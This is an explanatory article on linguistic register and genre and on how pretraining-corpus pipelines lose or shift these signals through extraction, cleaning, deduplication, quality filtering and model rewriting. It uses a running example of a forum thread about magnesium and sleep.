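# Preserving register and genre information when curating pretraining corpora

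## What are register and genre, and how do readers use them?

A register is a variety of text with linguistic features typical of a particular situation of use, such as a news report, a recipe or a forum discussion. A genre is a conventional kind of text, and computational researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Both matter for language models because a model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of mostly web pages. The people who build these corpora usually keep a page's words but drop its web address, layout and date, and their filters change how much of each kind of text remains. Researchers have only recently started to measure what a model loses as a result and what it gains if the information stays in, mostly on small models.

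Readers routinely use register and genre to judge claims. Suppose three web pages claim that magnesium tablets help people fall asleep. The first is an encyclopedia entry. Its prose is impersonal, the claim has a footnote and perhaps a remark on how small the trials were, and the reader knows that other editors can correct the page. The second is a forum reply in which someone with a username writes "I" a lot and reports two good weeks, and someone else answers below that the tablets did nothing for them. The third is an advertisement that addresses the reader as "you", cites a satisfied customer and shows a price next to the claim. Most readers would believe the encyclopedia entry most and the advertisement least, though not on every question. The person in the forum may be the best source on whether the tablets upset the stomach, and the advertiser is the best source on the price.

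Some of these cues are in the text itself, such as pronouns and hedges, and others are outside it, such as the web address, the logo and the buy button. A seller can easily write an advertisement that reads like an encyclopedia entry, and then readers can recognize it as an advertisement only from the cues outside the text.

### Register and its neighbours

The linguist Douglas Biber, whose work underlies most of this field, describes a register by its situation, its linguistic features and the function that links them. The situation includes whether people speak or write, whether they can answer each other, and what they want to achieve. Someone reading a recipe is standing in a kitchen and needs to do things in order, so the text is full of commands and quantities. In a conversation, the speakers share a time and a place and cannot plan far ahead, so they say "I" and "you" and string short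 clauses together. In both cases, the features occur throughout the text because they serve a function that the situation requires.

Biber, Egbert and Davies explain in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web* that genre features also go with particular situations, but by convention. A business letter has a date and the recipient's name at the top. Each appears once, in a fixed place, and the letter would still serve its purpose without them. The linguists concede that the distinction between register and genre blurs when ordinary people classify web pages, because people attend to both kinds of feature. In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) trace the term "genre" to discourse analysis and "register" to corpus linguistics, and add that the difference has hardly mattered for automatic classification.

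Topic is what a text is about, and texts in different registers can share a topic. A research article, a recipe and a sermon can all be about bread. Style reflects the taste of an author or a period, so two reporters can write sports reports on the same match in different styles. The source of a document is where it came from, usually its website or publisher, and one source can hold many registers. A newspaper's site has news reports, editorials, recipes, legal terms and readers' comments, so a reader who knows only the address cannot tell which of these is on the page. A community is the group of people who produce a text and share its norms and language variety, such as the regulars of a patients' forum.

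"Variety" is the broadest of these terms. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) use it for any population of texts defined by external facts about how people produced them. They single out the writers' social background, which defines a dialect; the context in which they write, which defines a register; and the time of writing, which defines a period. These facts can be combined, as in their example of twentieth-century Scottish novels by women.

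### How linguists measure register

Biber's main tool is multi-dimensional analysis. In the first step, a program counts dozens of grammatical features in every text in a collection, including pronouns, conditional clauses, nouns, and adjectives in front of nouns. It converts the counts to rates so that long and short texts are comparable. The result is a table with one row for each text and one column for each feature.

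The next step is to find the features that rise and fall together across texts. For this the analyst uses factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many measured ones. The teaching page *Factor Analysis and Multidimensional Analysis* compares it to a calculus test. If many students answer many questions, one hidden factor, how good each student is at calculus, explains most of the variation in their scores. With documents the hidden factors might be formality or the density of information. In symbols,

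$$X = FL + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ is the table of counts, $F$ gives each document's position on each factor, $L$ gives the loadings (how strongly each factor bears on each feature), and $\varepsilon$ is noise peculiar to single features. With $n$ documents, $p$ features and $m$ factors, $F$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and $m$ is far smaller than $p$.

The analyst then uses judgment, not a formula, to decide what communicative function the features that load on a factor share, and names the dimension after it. This step rests on the claim, made by Biber and Egbert in *Register Variation on the Searchable Web*, that sets of co-occurring features with a shared function describe register differences better than single features do. In Biber's studies of general English and of university English, one end of the strongest dimension has verbs, dependent clauses, pronouns and adverbials, reflecting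 speakers' heavy use of clauses. The other end has nouns, adjectives and prepositional phrases, because academic writers pack information into noun phrases.

Finally, the analyst scores each text on the dimension, usually by adding its standardised rates for the features at one end and subtracting those for the features at the other. A phone call scores far towards the clause end and a research article far towards the noun end. An email can score close to the phone call, so the dimension does not simply separate speech from writing.

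*Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) compares 723 American conversations with 429 academic research articles to measure how well register predicts linguistic differences between texts. The last column below shows $r^2$, the share of the variation between texts explained by which of the two registers a text belongs to.

| Feature | Conversation (mean) | Academic writing (mean) | $r^2$ |
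|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbial clauses | 7.1 | 3.6 | .35 |
| Verb with a that-clause ("I think that…") | 10.8 | 2.6 | .66 |
| Nouns in front of nouns ("research article") | 19.0 | 57.4 | .52 |
| Adjectives in front of nouns | 16.5 | 57.1 | .84 |
| Prepositional phrases after nouns ("the end of the road") | 6.3 | 51.9 | .94 |

An $r^2$ of .94 is very high for research on language. But Biber chose the two ends of the scale, and comparing travel blogs with personal blogs is unlikely to produce figures like these.

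Registers differ even in their use of single words. In samples of 1,000 that-clauses from each register, speakers in conversation left out the word "that" 86% of the time ("I thought you did it"), newspaper writers 27% of the time and academic writers 6%. Of the 133 four-word sequences that are common in conversation, such as "I don't know if", only four are also common in academic prose. The same verb can also take different objects. In conversation people "have lunch" and "have fun", while in informational writing findings "have implications".

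Register also changes how strongly other factors affect grammar. Newspaper writers drop "that" over 70% of the time when both clauses have the same subject, but only about 15% of the time when the subjects differ. In conversation, the same factor makes almost no difference, because people drop the word over 80% of the time anyway. Biber concludes more generally that the average pattern in a mixed corpus, such as one that pools news and conversation, does not accurately describe any register in it.

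Not every linguist has found effects like this. Stefanowitsch and Gries (2008) examined which verbs go with the passive and concluded that the split between speech and writing made essentially no difference to the construction's meaning. Biber's reply is partly about method. Their statistic combines how often a combination occurs with how strongly a verb prefers one form, so it ranks "be extruded" and "be adduced" among the passives most typical of speech, although hardly anyone says them. By simple counts, 25% of main verbs are passive in academic writing, against 2% in conversation. Biber admits that it is not completely clear how to reconcile the two analyses, but the counts reflect how often readers and listeners encounter the passive.

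*Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) compared corpora from different registers within each language, using the similarity between corpora to estimate how close the registers are. It found that register variation is stable across the 60 languages, so English is not a special case.

### The registers of the open web

In print, the publication a text appears in usually shows its register. News stories are in newspapers and recipes are in cookbooks. Web pages often lack this cue, as Biber and colleagues point out. A search for "horses" brings up a Wikipedia article and a newspaper story, whose registers are easy to name. It also brings up pages whose registers are hard to name, such as a university's information page, a guide to equine health and the sites of breed associations.

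Early researchers who classified web pages avoided this difficulty by choosing the classes first. They drew up a list of genres, collected typically about a thousand pages that matched it, and trained a program on them. Some of these programs scored well on their own collections, but according to Henriksson and colleagues they failed to capture the full range of online language, because pages that fitted no class were never collected. Biber and Egbert note that most earlier linguistic studies focused on what seemed new about the internet, such as blogs, tweets and emoticons, so surprisingly little was known about everything else. Researchers also had no shared list of classes, and a joint effort to agree on one faded out after reaching 78 categories.

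Biber and colleagues started from web pages instead. They took 48,571 pages from Google results for very common three-word strings such as "is not the", and recruited 908 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, at 11 cents a page. Four people classified each page. In pilot tests, people had been asked to name the register outright, and agreement was sometimes below 50%. So in the main study, the raters first answered simpler questions about the situation. They said whether the text began as speech or writing, whether several people interact in it, and whether its purpose is to narrate, inform, give an opinion, persuade or instruct. Then they picked a specific label from a short list.

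At least three of the four raters agreed on the general register of about 69% of the pages, and on the specific register of about 51%. Corrected for chance, agreement on the general register was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which counts as moderate. The mix of pages would surprise most users. Narrative pages, mainly news and sports reports, made up 31.2% of the corpus, informational description 14.5% and opinion about 11%. Encyclopedia articles made up less than 1%. Pages that describe something in order to sell it made up only about 1.6%, but the researchers had removed sidebars and excluded pages with fewer than 75 words, where much advertising appears.

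The resulting scheme is called CORE, after the Corpus of Online Registers of English. It originally had eight main registers and nearly 50 subregisters. Later researchers dropped those that were rare or vague, kept small but distinctive ones such as recipes, and added a class for machine translation. Henriksson and colleagues apply a version of this revised scheme to 72,504 documents in 16 languages. Their version has 25 labels, nine for main registers and 16 for subregisters.

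| Main register | Subregisters |
|---|---|
| Narrative | News report; sports report; narrative blog |
| Informational description | Encyclopedia article; research article; description of a thing or person; FAQ; legal terms and conditions |
| Opinion | Review; opinion blog; religious blog or sermon; advice |
| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell; news and opinion blog or editorial |
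| How-to or instructions | Recipe |
| Spoken | Interview |
| Interactive discussion | none |
| Lyrical | none |
| Machine-translated | none |

A document often fits a main register but none of its subregisters, in which case it gets only the main label. A document can also get more than one label if it combines features of several registers. These hybrids make up as much as a quarter of web documents. One Swedish page in the collection opens with the author's breakfast before a day of berry-picking, moves on to the merits of pork with peppers, and ends with a standard recipe for scrambled eggs.

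Biber and colleagues give good evidence that "hybrid" pages, on which raters split two against two, mix main registers and don't just reflect random disagreement. The eight main registers allow 28 possible pairs, and random disagreement would have spread the splits over many of them. Only seven pairs were common, and two of these, narrative with information and narrative with opinion, accounted for about 60% of the split pages. This evidence doesn't extend to the subregisters, where the splits covered 269 different pairs with little pattern, so the broad labels deserve more confidence than the fine ones.

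Corpus builders have since adopted the scheme from linguistics. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) automatically assigns the same 25 labels to a collection of web text for training language models. The English part of the collection is 27.1% informational description, 6.5% interactive discussion and 1.8% instructions.

### How far people rely on the speaker and the manner

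*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) summarises psychological research on how children choose whom to believe, a habit that starts early. Preschoolers notice which adults have named familiar objects correctly and ask them for the names of new ones. They prefer an informant who was right unaided to one who needed help, and they weigh a speaker's credentials against how plausible the claim already seemed. Children trust an expert only slightly beyond the expert's field, but they take incompetence in one thing as a sign of incompetence in many.

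The largest study of adults is by Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022), who tested 10,195 people in 24 countries. Participants read obscure, spiritual-sounding statements with no real content, for example about "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Each statement was attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader, and participants rated its credibility. They gave the scientist more credit. In a sample of 301 participants that Guan drew from the data, balanced by country and religiosity, the average ratings were 4.34 for the scientist and 3.69 for the spiritual leader on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the statements give a reader nothing to check, the gap can only come from the attribution.

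There is less evidence on manner. Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022) tested how people's confidence in a belief changes when a trusted expert who shares it admits not knowing how it works. The expert called the mechanism either "unknown" or "a mystery". Confidence in religious beliefs fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale after either phrase. Confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 1.00 point after "unknown" and 1.13 after "mystery". The domain clearly mattered, but the phrase may not have. Guan estimates that "mystery" lowered confidence in scientific beliefs by only 0.10 points more than "unknown", with a standard error of 0.14. None of these experiments had the same speaker make the same claim in different registers. They support the first half of the magnesium example, that readers care who is talking, much better than the second half, that readers respond to the kind of prose.

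Readers are not always right to rely on such cues. Hoogeveen and colleagues' participants gave extra credence to meaningless sentences. Readers can tell from a page's register what the page is for and what checks texts of that kind usually pass, but a fabricated research article has the same nouns, hedges and references as a genuine one.

Readers also misjudge the register itself, especially when the writer has an interest in hiding it. In the study by Biber and colleagues, raters agreed least on informational persuasion, which is mostly description with intent to sell. All four raters chose this label for 216 pages. Exactly one rater chose it for another 4,506 pages, which the others often labelled as plain information or opinion. The lone rater may have been the one who was wrong, so 4,506 is not a count of disguised advertisements. Still, ordinary web users looking at the same page often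 could not agree whether it was meant to sell them something.

### What a language model is a model of

Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict text. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every candidate for the next one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) states the task exactly: the model assigns each token a log probability given the tokens before it, and these add up to the log probability of the whole text,

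$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually train it further before it becomes a chat assistant. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts or questions with a scoring rule. For example, the benchmark collection in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* includes Wikipedia text, tweets in African American English, and samples of English from several regions, because a model can predict one variety well and another poorly.

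Biber's figures show why register matters for predicting the next token. When a that-clause follows a verb, speakers in conversation keep the word "that" only 14% of the time and academic writers keep it 94% of the time, so the likely first word of the clause depends on the register. Training therefore rewards a model for inferring the register from earlier text, even when the text has no register label.

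Grieve and colleagues argue more generally that every language model is a model of some variety of language, or a mixture of varieties, even if its makers never considered which. A variety here is a population of texts. A corpus is a sample from such a population, so a model trained on it learns how people use language in that population. This holds even when the makers aim for English in general, because any set of documents represents, though perhaps badly, at least the smallest variety that covers them all. For example, they say that a few emails and transcribed conversations from Great Britain do represent British English, "just not very well".

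In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines a corpus that is 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news and 20% social media posts. Changing those proportions would change what the corpus is a sample of, and therefore what a model trained on it is a model of. A model trained only on American English would be less likely to correctly interpret a British driver's mention of the boot of a car.

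Grieve and colleagues believe that many of the problems of language models come from a mismatch between the variety a model is meant to represent and the variety in its corpus. One of their examples is ChatGPT, which was adapted for dialogue but produces language that is much less diverse and more artificial than everyday conversation. The article presents an argument and reports no experiments. The claim that mismatch causes many problems is close to true by definition, because they define a variety so broadly, but only training runs can settle whether better-matched corpora make better models. They say that compiling a representative corpus requires knowing which smaller varieties make up the larger one and sampling from each. The compiler therefore needs to know, at least roughly, who wrote each document, in what situation and when.

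## Where do data pipelines lose these signals?

A web page still has much of this information when a crawler saves it. For example, a patients' forum might have a thread titled "Magnesium for sleep?" in which Tom reports two good weeks on the tablets. Ines quotes him and replies that they only upset her stomach, and a pharmacist tells her that the trials were small. The saved page has the forum's address, the user names and dates, the links, and the indentation that shows who is answering whom. Little of this reaches a language model in training, and the whole thread may be left out.

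A pipeline can remove metadata, such as a page's URL, and structure, such as headings and the order of replies. It can also drop whole pages, and if it drops forum threads more often than other pages, forum text makes up a smaller share of the corpus. Metadata is easy to restore if someone has stored it with the text, but restoring structure usually requires the original page. A change in the mix of text is the easiest loss to miss, because people notice it only if they count each kind of text before and after pages are dropped.

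### From the raw page to plain text

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots dating back to 2007. It offers each page both as an archive file, which contains the full page code and details of the visit such as the address and time, and as plain text extracted by a simple program. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that the plain text Common Crawl provides contained too many menus and other leftovers. To build FineWeb, Hugging Face's 15-trillion-token English corpus, they ran a better extraction program on the archive files instead. Small models trained on the result scored higher than those trained on Common Crawl's plain text.

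Corpus builders have chosen different extractors. Google's C4 is the oldest corpus in the table below. The Allen Institute for AI built Dolma, and Nvidia built Nemotron-CC.

| Where the text comes from | Corpora | What it tends to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's ready-made text | C4, RedPajama, the original Dolma | Nearly everything, menus included |
| trafilatura | RefinedWeb, FineWeb, HPLT | Main text with lists, tables and comments |
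| resiliparse | DCLM | Main text, picked by fast rules about the page code |
| jusText | The Pile, Nemotron-CC | Blocks of full sentences, usually without tables |

jusText judges each block of a page by its length, its density of links and its share of common function words, so it would probably throw out the shortest replies in the thread. trafilatura is more likely to keep them. But plain text has no nesting. Even if every post survives, the pharmacist's reply to Ines is just the next paragraph, and a reader can no longer be sure whom she is correcting.

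The choice of extractor influences which sites get into a corpus, even when it makes little difference to benchmark scores. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three extractors, applied DCLM's filters to each result and trained models on what remained. For models with one billion parameters, the average scores with resiliparse and trafilatura differed by less than those from repeated runs of the same set-up. But 61% of the surviving pages survived under only one of the three extractors. On about a quarter of the websites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor supplied 60% or more of those pages. The researchers did not count registers.

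Damaging tables during text extraction can hurt a model's performance. jusText generally deletes tables, trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells, and resiliparse sometimes merges columns. Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on mixes in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the models scored 11.9 when the text was extracted with resiliparse, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText.

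An extractor that preserves more of the page also helps more broadly. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to label each block of a page as main content or not, then converted the main content to Markdown, a plain-text notation that marks headings and lists. With the same filters applied afterwards, models trained on this text averaged 50.82% on 13 benchmarks, against 49.74% for models trained on text extracted with trafilatura. The gain is small, and it combines the effects of picking better blocks and preserving more of their structure. Neither team reports testing whether a model can still identify who is answering whom.

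C4's builders kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, which deletes nearly every heading. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, points out that they intended this as a quality rule and never described it as a decision about structure. Meta deliberately removed Markdown from the Llama 3 corpus because it found that the markers hurt a model trained mainly on web text.

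Freeburg also measured how well five base models, with between 0.6 and 8.2 billion parameters, predicted the prose after a heading. Changing the heading's notation made no difference, but deleting the heading made the prose measurably harder to predict. So an extractor can safely turn "## Side effects" into a bare line that reads "Side effects", but dropping the line removes information that helps a model predict the text. Freeburg proposes training on copies with and without headings, because working out from the prose where a new part begins may be a useful skill for a model to learn. The deleted lines would be stored in a separate file.

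Extraction also separates most of the metadata from the text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) write in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that preprocessing systematically discards source, author and time. This is true of the data models are usually trained on, but less true of the published files. FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, stores each document's URL, but people training models tend to read only the text column. Records in the web corpus *Ultra FineWeb L1* include the URL, crawl time and archived page identifier, so anyone can go back to the original.

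The crawl date is a poor substitute for the publication date. One casino page in that corpus has the date 10 December 2023 in its address but was crawled in July 2025. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own pipeline with those of FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, and finds that none of the four extracts metadata such as the publication date from the page. Sometimes the date survives by chance because it is part of the text, as in a newspaper story in *Ultra FineWeb L1* that still opens with its headline, its time of publication in August 2000 and the reporter's name.

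Some researchers do extract pages again, although Freeburg argues that nobody does and that only a new extraction can restore lost notation. Li and colleagues re-extracted pages for their own experiments. They also describe how the Nemotron-CC-Math team recovered formulas by reprocessing pages from existing mathematics datasets, which was possible because those datasets had kept the page addresses.

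### Language identification and cleaning rules

Next, a classifier identifies each page's language. FineWeb's pipeline removes pages from blocklisted adult sites, then every page with an English score below 0.65. Because the score covers the whole page, the filter can remove a thread that switches between English and Tagalog, including its English posts. Mistakes are rare for English but common for languages with close relatives. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had native or fluent speakers check samples of the latest release of HPLT, the multilingual collection with register labels. They estimate that 66% to 75% of the texts in the Bosnian part are in another language, mostly Serbian. In the Asturian part, 19% to 31% are in another language, often Spanish. If a filtered corpus has no pointer back to the crawl, its users can't recover the pages removed at this step.

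The same checkers looked for navigation text, truncated passages, and headings or list items that run into the surrounding text. They found these artifacts in an estimated 29% to 43% of English documents, although HPLT's developers had tuned trafilatura for quality. The estimate for German was 0% to 3%. Differences between checkers probably explain part of this gap, because the guidelines were vague. For example, one Czech checker called 34% of texts unnatural and another called only 1% unnatural.

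Rules based on simple counts come next. C4's rule about final punctuation would keep the thread's title, which ends in a question mark, but it would delete the user names and dates, leaving the posts as a run of anonymous sentences. C4's builders also removed Wikipedia's footnote numbers and the tag "[citation needed]", one of the most explicit marks of doubtful reliability on the web. Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule was the most useful of C4's filters on HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. They rejected the rule because it removed about 30% of all tokens.

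The researchers replaced the earlier filter with three rules that remove whole documents. The rules remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. To choose these thresholds, the researchers compared over 50 statistics across a better and a worse set of pages from a 2013 snapshot. Together the rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one percentage point.

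These rules can remove forum threads. Suppose the extractor turns ten posts into 40 lines, with a user name, a date and two lines of text for each post. The 20 lines with names and dates are all short. If seven lines of text are also short, such as "Same here", then 27 of the 40 lines are below the limit and the page is removed. With six, it would have stayed. The rule about repeated lines can also remove a thread if someone quotes an earlier post to show whom they are answering and the quotation makes up a tenth of the page. Penedo and colleagues did not report how many forum threads their rules removed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

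A language model can make finer cuts. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, had GPT-4o mini label every line in 20,000 FineWeb documents as either clean or low quality for a reason of the model's own wording. The result was 547 reasons, which the researchers pruned and grouped into eight. They then trained a small classifier to score the lines of a ten-billion-token sample. About 86% of the labelled lines were clean. Many of the others are exactly the lines by which a reader recognises a source:

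| Category of low-quality line | Share of all lines |
|---|---|
| Bibliographical and citation references | 2.67% |
| Promotion and spam | 2.23% |
| Contact and identification information | 1.19% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 1.00% |
| Legal and administrative content | 0.91% |

The lowest-scoring lines included the header "FOR IMMEDIATE RELEASE", which identifies a press release, and a bank's copyright notice. Without the header, a company's praise for its own product reads much more like news.

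Henriksson and colleagues tested the cleaning by training GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, five on each version of the data. Models trained without the worst 8% or 25% of the text did slightly better on HellaSwag, and they reached the best score of the models trained on uncleaned data about a third sooner. But HellaSwag doesn't test whether a model still recognises a press release, and the experiment had no control with the same amount of text removed at random. Henriksson and colleagues also remark that a good language model should recognise text such as copyright notices. They published the scores alongside the full text, so users can undo the cleaning by keeping every line. Users can also train a classifier for the separate categories, then remove navigation menus and keep citations.

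### Deduplication

The web has many copies, and training on the same text too often harms a model. FineWeb's pipeline finds near-copies with MinHash, a method that boils each document's five-word sequences down to a set of short fingerprints. It computes 112 fingerprints and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as copies if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If they share a fraction $s$ of their five-word sequences, the chance of this is

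$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}.$$

Two documents with a similarity of 0.5 have about a 5% chance of being matched. The chance rises to 77% at 0.75, and a match is almost certain at 0.9. The program then keeps one random document from each cluster of copies.

If a site that relies on copied content has republished the magnesium thread, deduplication may keep the copy and delete the original. The metadata then contains the copier's address, so anyone who later adds source labels to the corpus would label the thread wrongly. Researchers also can't tell how widely a text had spread unless the pipeline stores the number of copies.

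Deduplication can also change the mix of text. Penedo and colleagues first removed copies across all 96 snapshots at once, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and the remaining text was worse than the deleted text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages had presumably stayed online and appeared again in later snapshots. For the final FineWeb, they therefore removed copies only within each snapshot.

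For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues removed copies across snapshots, except in English, Russian and Chinese. The most frequent subregisters changed from narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles in the previous release to news reports and descriptions with intent to sell. The researchers think deduplication is the likely cause, which is supported by a fall from more than 20 to seven in the number of languages in which Wikipedia supplies at least a quarter of the documents. But they had also added much more Common Crawl data, tuned the extractor and retrained the register classifier, so nobody can say how much of the shift is due to deduplication.

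Some projects mark copies and let users decide whether to remove them. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for 983,004 scanned volumes that identifies duplicate paragraphs without removing them, though it does remove page numbers and running headers. RedPajama v2 consists of 84 unfiltered snapshots with labels from several filters. HPLT lists three releases on its download site. Oepen and colleagues have announced a fourth that will include all documents from before deduplication and filtering, close to 500 terabytes compressed. Researchers could use data like this to measure which registers each step removes.

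### Filtering, mixing and packing

If the thread is still in the corpus, a quality filter scores it. These filters can remove most of the data. The FineWeb-Edu filter favors pages that resemble school-level teaching material and keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

Mixing decides how often the model sees each group of surviving documents. The 5.9-trillion-token mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's open model, comes from the third version of Dolma. Its builders divided web pages by 24 topics and 20 quality levels, but not by format. A forum thread and an encyclopedia entry about sleep therefore fall into the same group if their quality scores are similar, and the builders cannot raise the share of one without also raising the other.

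Mixing can also make a whole kind of text rare. According to Freeburg, books were about 15% of The Pile in 2020, 4.5% of the mix for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024. Dolma 3 has no books source. In principle, curators can easily reverse this change by adding books again, but they need the right to use them.

Finally, software packs the documents into fixed-length sequences, which are 8,192 tokens long for *Olmo 3*. A long thread has to be split, and the second piece may start in the middle of the pharmacist's reply, with no title and no sign of the forum. *Moby-Dick* is split into 35 pieces at this length. A label at the top of the document would reach only the first piece, so Fan and colleagues repeated the address at the start of every piece when they trained models with labels. Packing leaves the stored corpus intact, so trainers can pack it differently from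 one run to the next.

### When the wording still gives the source away

A model can often tell a forum post from an advertisement by its wording, so one could object that losing these signals matters little. For example, the casino page in *Ultra FineWeb L1* recommends "big-rated playing websites", and almost anyone could guess what kind of site published it without seeing the address.

How far the wording goes depends on the probability of a source $s$ given a text $t$, which follows from Bayes' rule:

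$$P(s\mid t)=\frac{P(t\mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'}P(t\mid s')\,P(s')}.$$

Here $P(s)$ is how common the source is in the corpus, and $P(t\mid s)$ is how likely that source is to produce this text. The wording helps identify the source only to the extent that some sources are more likely than others to produce it.

Suppose a short factual sentence, "Magnesium contributes to normal muscle function", comes from either an encyclopedia or a shop. Shop pages outnumber encyclopedia entries nine to one, but the sentence is three times as likely to appear in an encyclopedia entry. The odds that it comes from the encyclopedia are then three to nine, a 25% chance. Five independent clues of this strength, instead of one, would raise the chance to 96%. Long texts usually contain many clues, so most whole documents contain enough evidence to identify their register.

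More text does not always help identify a document's source or genre. A good parody of a news report is worded like one throughout, and a dry parody may contain nothing impossible, but the name of the satirical site shows that it is satire. When a site copies a newspaper article, both publish the same words, so $P(t\mid s)$ is the same for both and the text cannot show which one it came from.

The position of these signals also matters, because a model predicts each token from the ones before it. If an advertisement opens like an encyclopedia entry and ends with "Order today", the model has predicted nearly all of it before reaching the evidence that it is an advertisement. The objection is therefore strongest for register and for long documents, and weakest for the publisher's identity, which is also what readers most need to know when someone is trying to deceive them.

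### When a model rewrites the page

Some corpus builders have a language model rewrite web pages before training, so the wording no longer reveals the original register. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential version of this method, called WRAP, in *Rephrasing the Web*. They prompted a seven-billion-parameter chat model to paraphrase passages from C4 in one of four styles: simple language for a small child, Wikipedia-like prose, dense scholarly language, or questions and answers. They then trained new models on a mix of originals and paraphrases. Training reached the same quality about three times faster. With equal computing power, accuracy on 13 question-answering tasks rose by more than two percentage points.

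In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia applied the idea at scale, rewriting low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and turning high-quality pages into question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages and lists of facts. About 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. An eight-billion-parameter model trained partly on this corpus scored five points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the two models' training data also differed in many other ways. The data company DatologyAI combined several rewriting strategies in *BeyondWeb* (2025). Averaged over 14 benchmarks, models trained on its data scored up to 2.6 points higher than models trained on Nemotron-CC's synthetic data, and training was up to 7.7 times faster than on ordinary web data.

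*MAGA* (2025), by Hao, Zhu and colleagues, makes genre an explicit setting. A model proposes several pairs of genre and audience for each document, then rewrites the document for each pair. The pharmacist's warning might become a dialogue for teenagers and a textbook passage for nursing students. This expanded a corpus of 195 billion tokens to 770 billion, and the larger corpus improved models of several sizes. The method adds genre variety to a corpus, but the new texts only imitate their genres, since no nursing lecturer wrote the textbook passage and no editor checked it.

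A Wikipedia-style rewrite of Tom's post could hide how weak its evidence is. Tom wrote that he had slept well for two weeks, though he had also given up coffee. A fluent paraphrase might read "Magnesium supplementation can improve sleep quality", which keeps the topic but omits that the evidence is one man who changed two things at once. The paraphrase also sounds more reliable than the post, so a model that has learned to associate encyclopedic prose with reliability would give the claim too much weight.

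It is unclear how often this happens. These four projects mainly report benchmark scores, prediction quality and training speed, which a missing "may" would hardly affect. Maini, Seto and colleagues limited passages to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information when paraphrasing longer ones. They also compared originals and paraphrases automatically and found their meanings similar, but this test is coarse. A paraphrase can pass it even if it leaves out a source that the original names.

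There is better evidence that chat models shift prose towards a register of their own. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) gave models the openings of human texts from several genres, including academic articles, news, fiction and blogs. They compared the models' continuations with the human ones, using the grammatical features from Biber's multi-dimensional analysis. Chat models used present participial clauses ("leaving him rested") two to five times as often as the human writers, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("improvement") one and a half to two times as often. Base models were closer to human writing, so much of the difference seems to come from the later training that turns them into chat models.

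The models in that experiment were continuing texts, so the exact rates may not carry over to rewritten corpora, where the model has an original to stay close to. Still, chat models usually do the rewriting, and a dense, noun-heavy style moves a forum post towards the academic end of Biber's scale. Counting the hedges, first-person pronouns and named sources in a sample of originals and their rewrites would show how much is lost, and would take very little compute compared with generating nearly two trillion tokens.

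## Which registers and communities do quality filters remove?

A quality filter scores every page and discards those with low scores. Builders of the common filters supply examples or a description of good text, and these come from a handful of registers. Pages in other registers, such as forum threads or shop pages, tend to score lower even when they are useful, although these filters have no rule against them.

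### How the filters score a page

OpenAI filtered the web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 model, using a classifier trained to distinguish a trusted reference corpus from random Common Crawl pages. The reference corpus consisted of Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. The classifier uses the words on a page to estimate the probability that the page comes from the reference corpus. OpenAI then sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page still had some chance of being included.

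The filter for DCLM, an open corpus from 2024, was trained on different examples. It uses fastText, a program that classifies text quickly by adding up learned weights for its words. Half of its good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training chat assistants, and half are high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The good examples therefore include forum posts, but only those that explain something to a stranger. In the magnesium thread, the pharmacist's reply might score well if it was long enough, but Tom's report of two good weeks probably would not.

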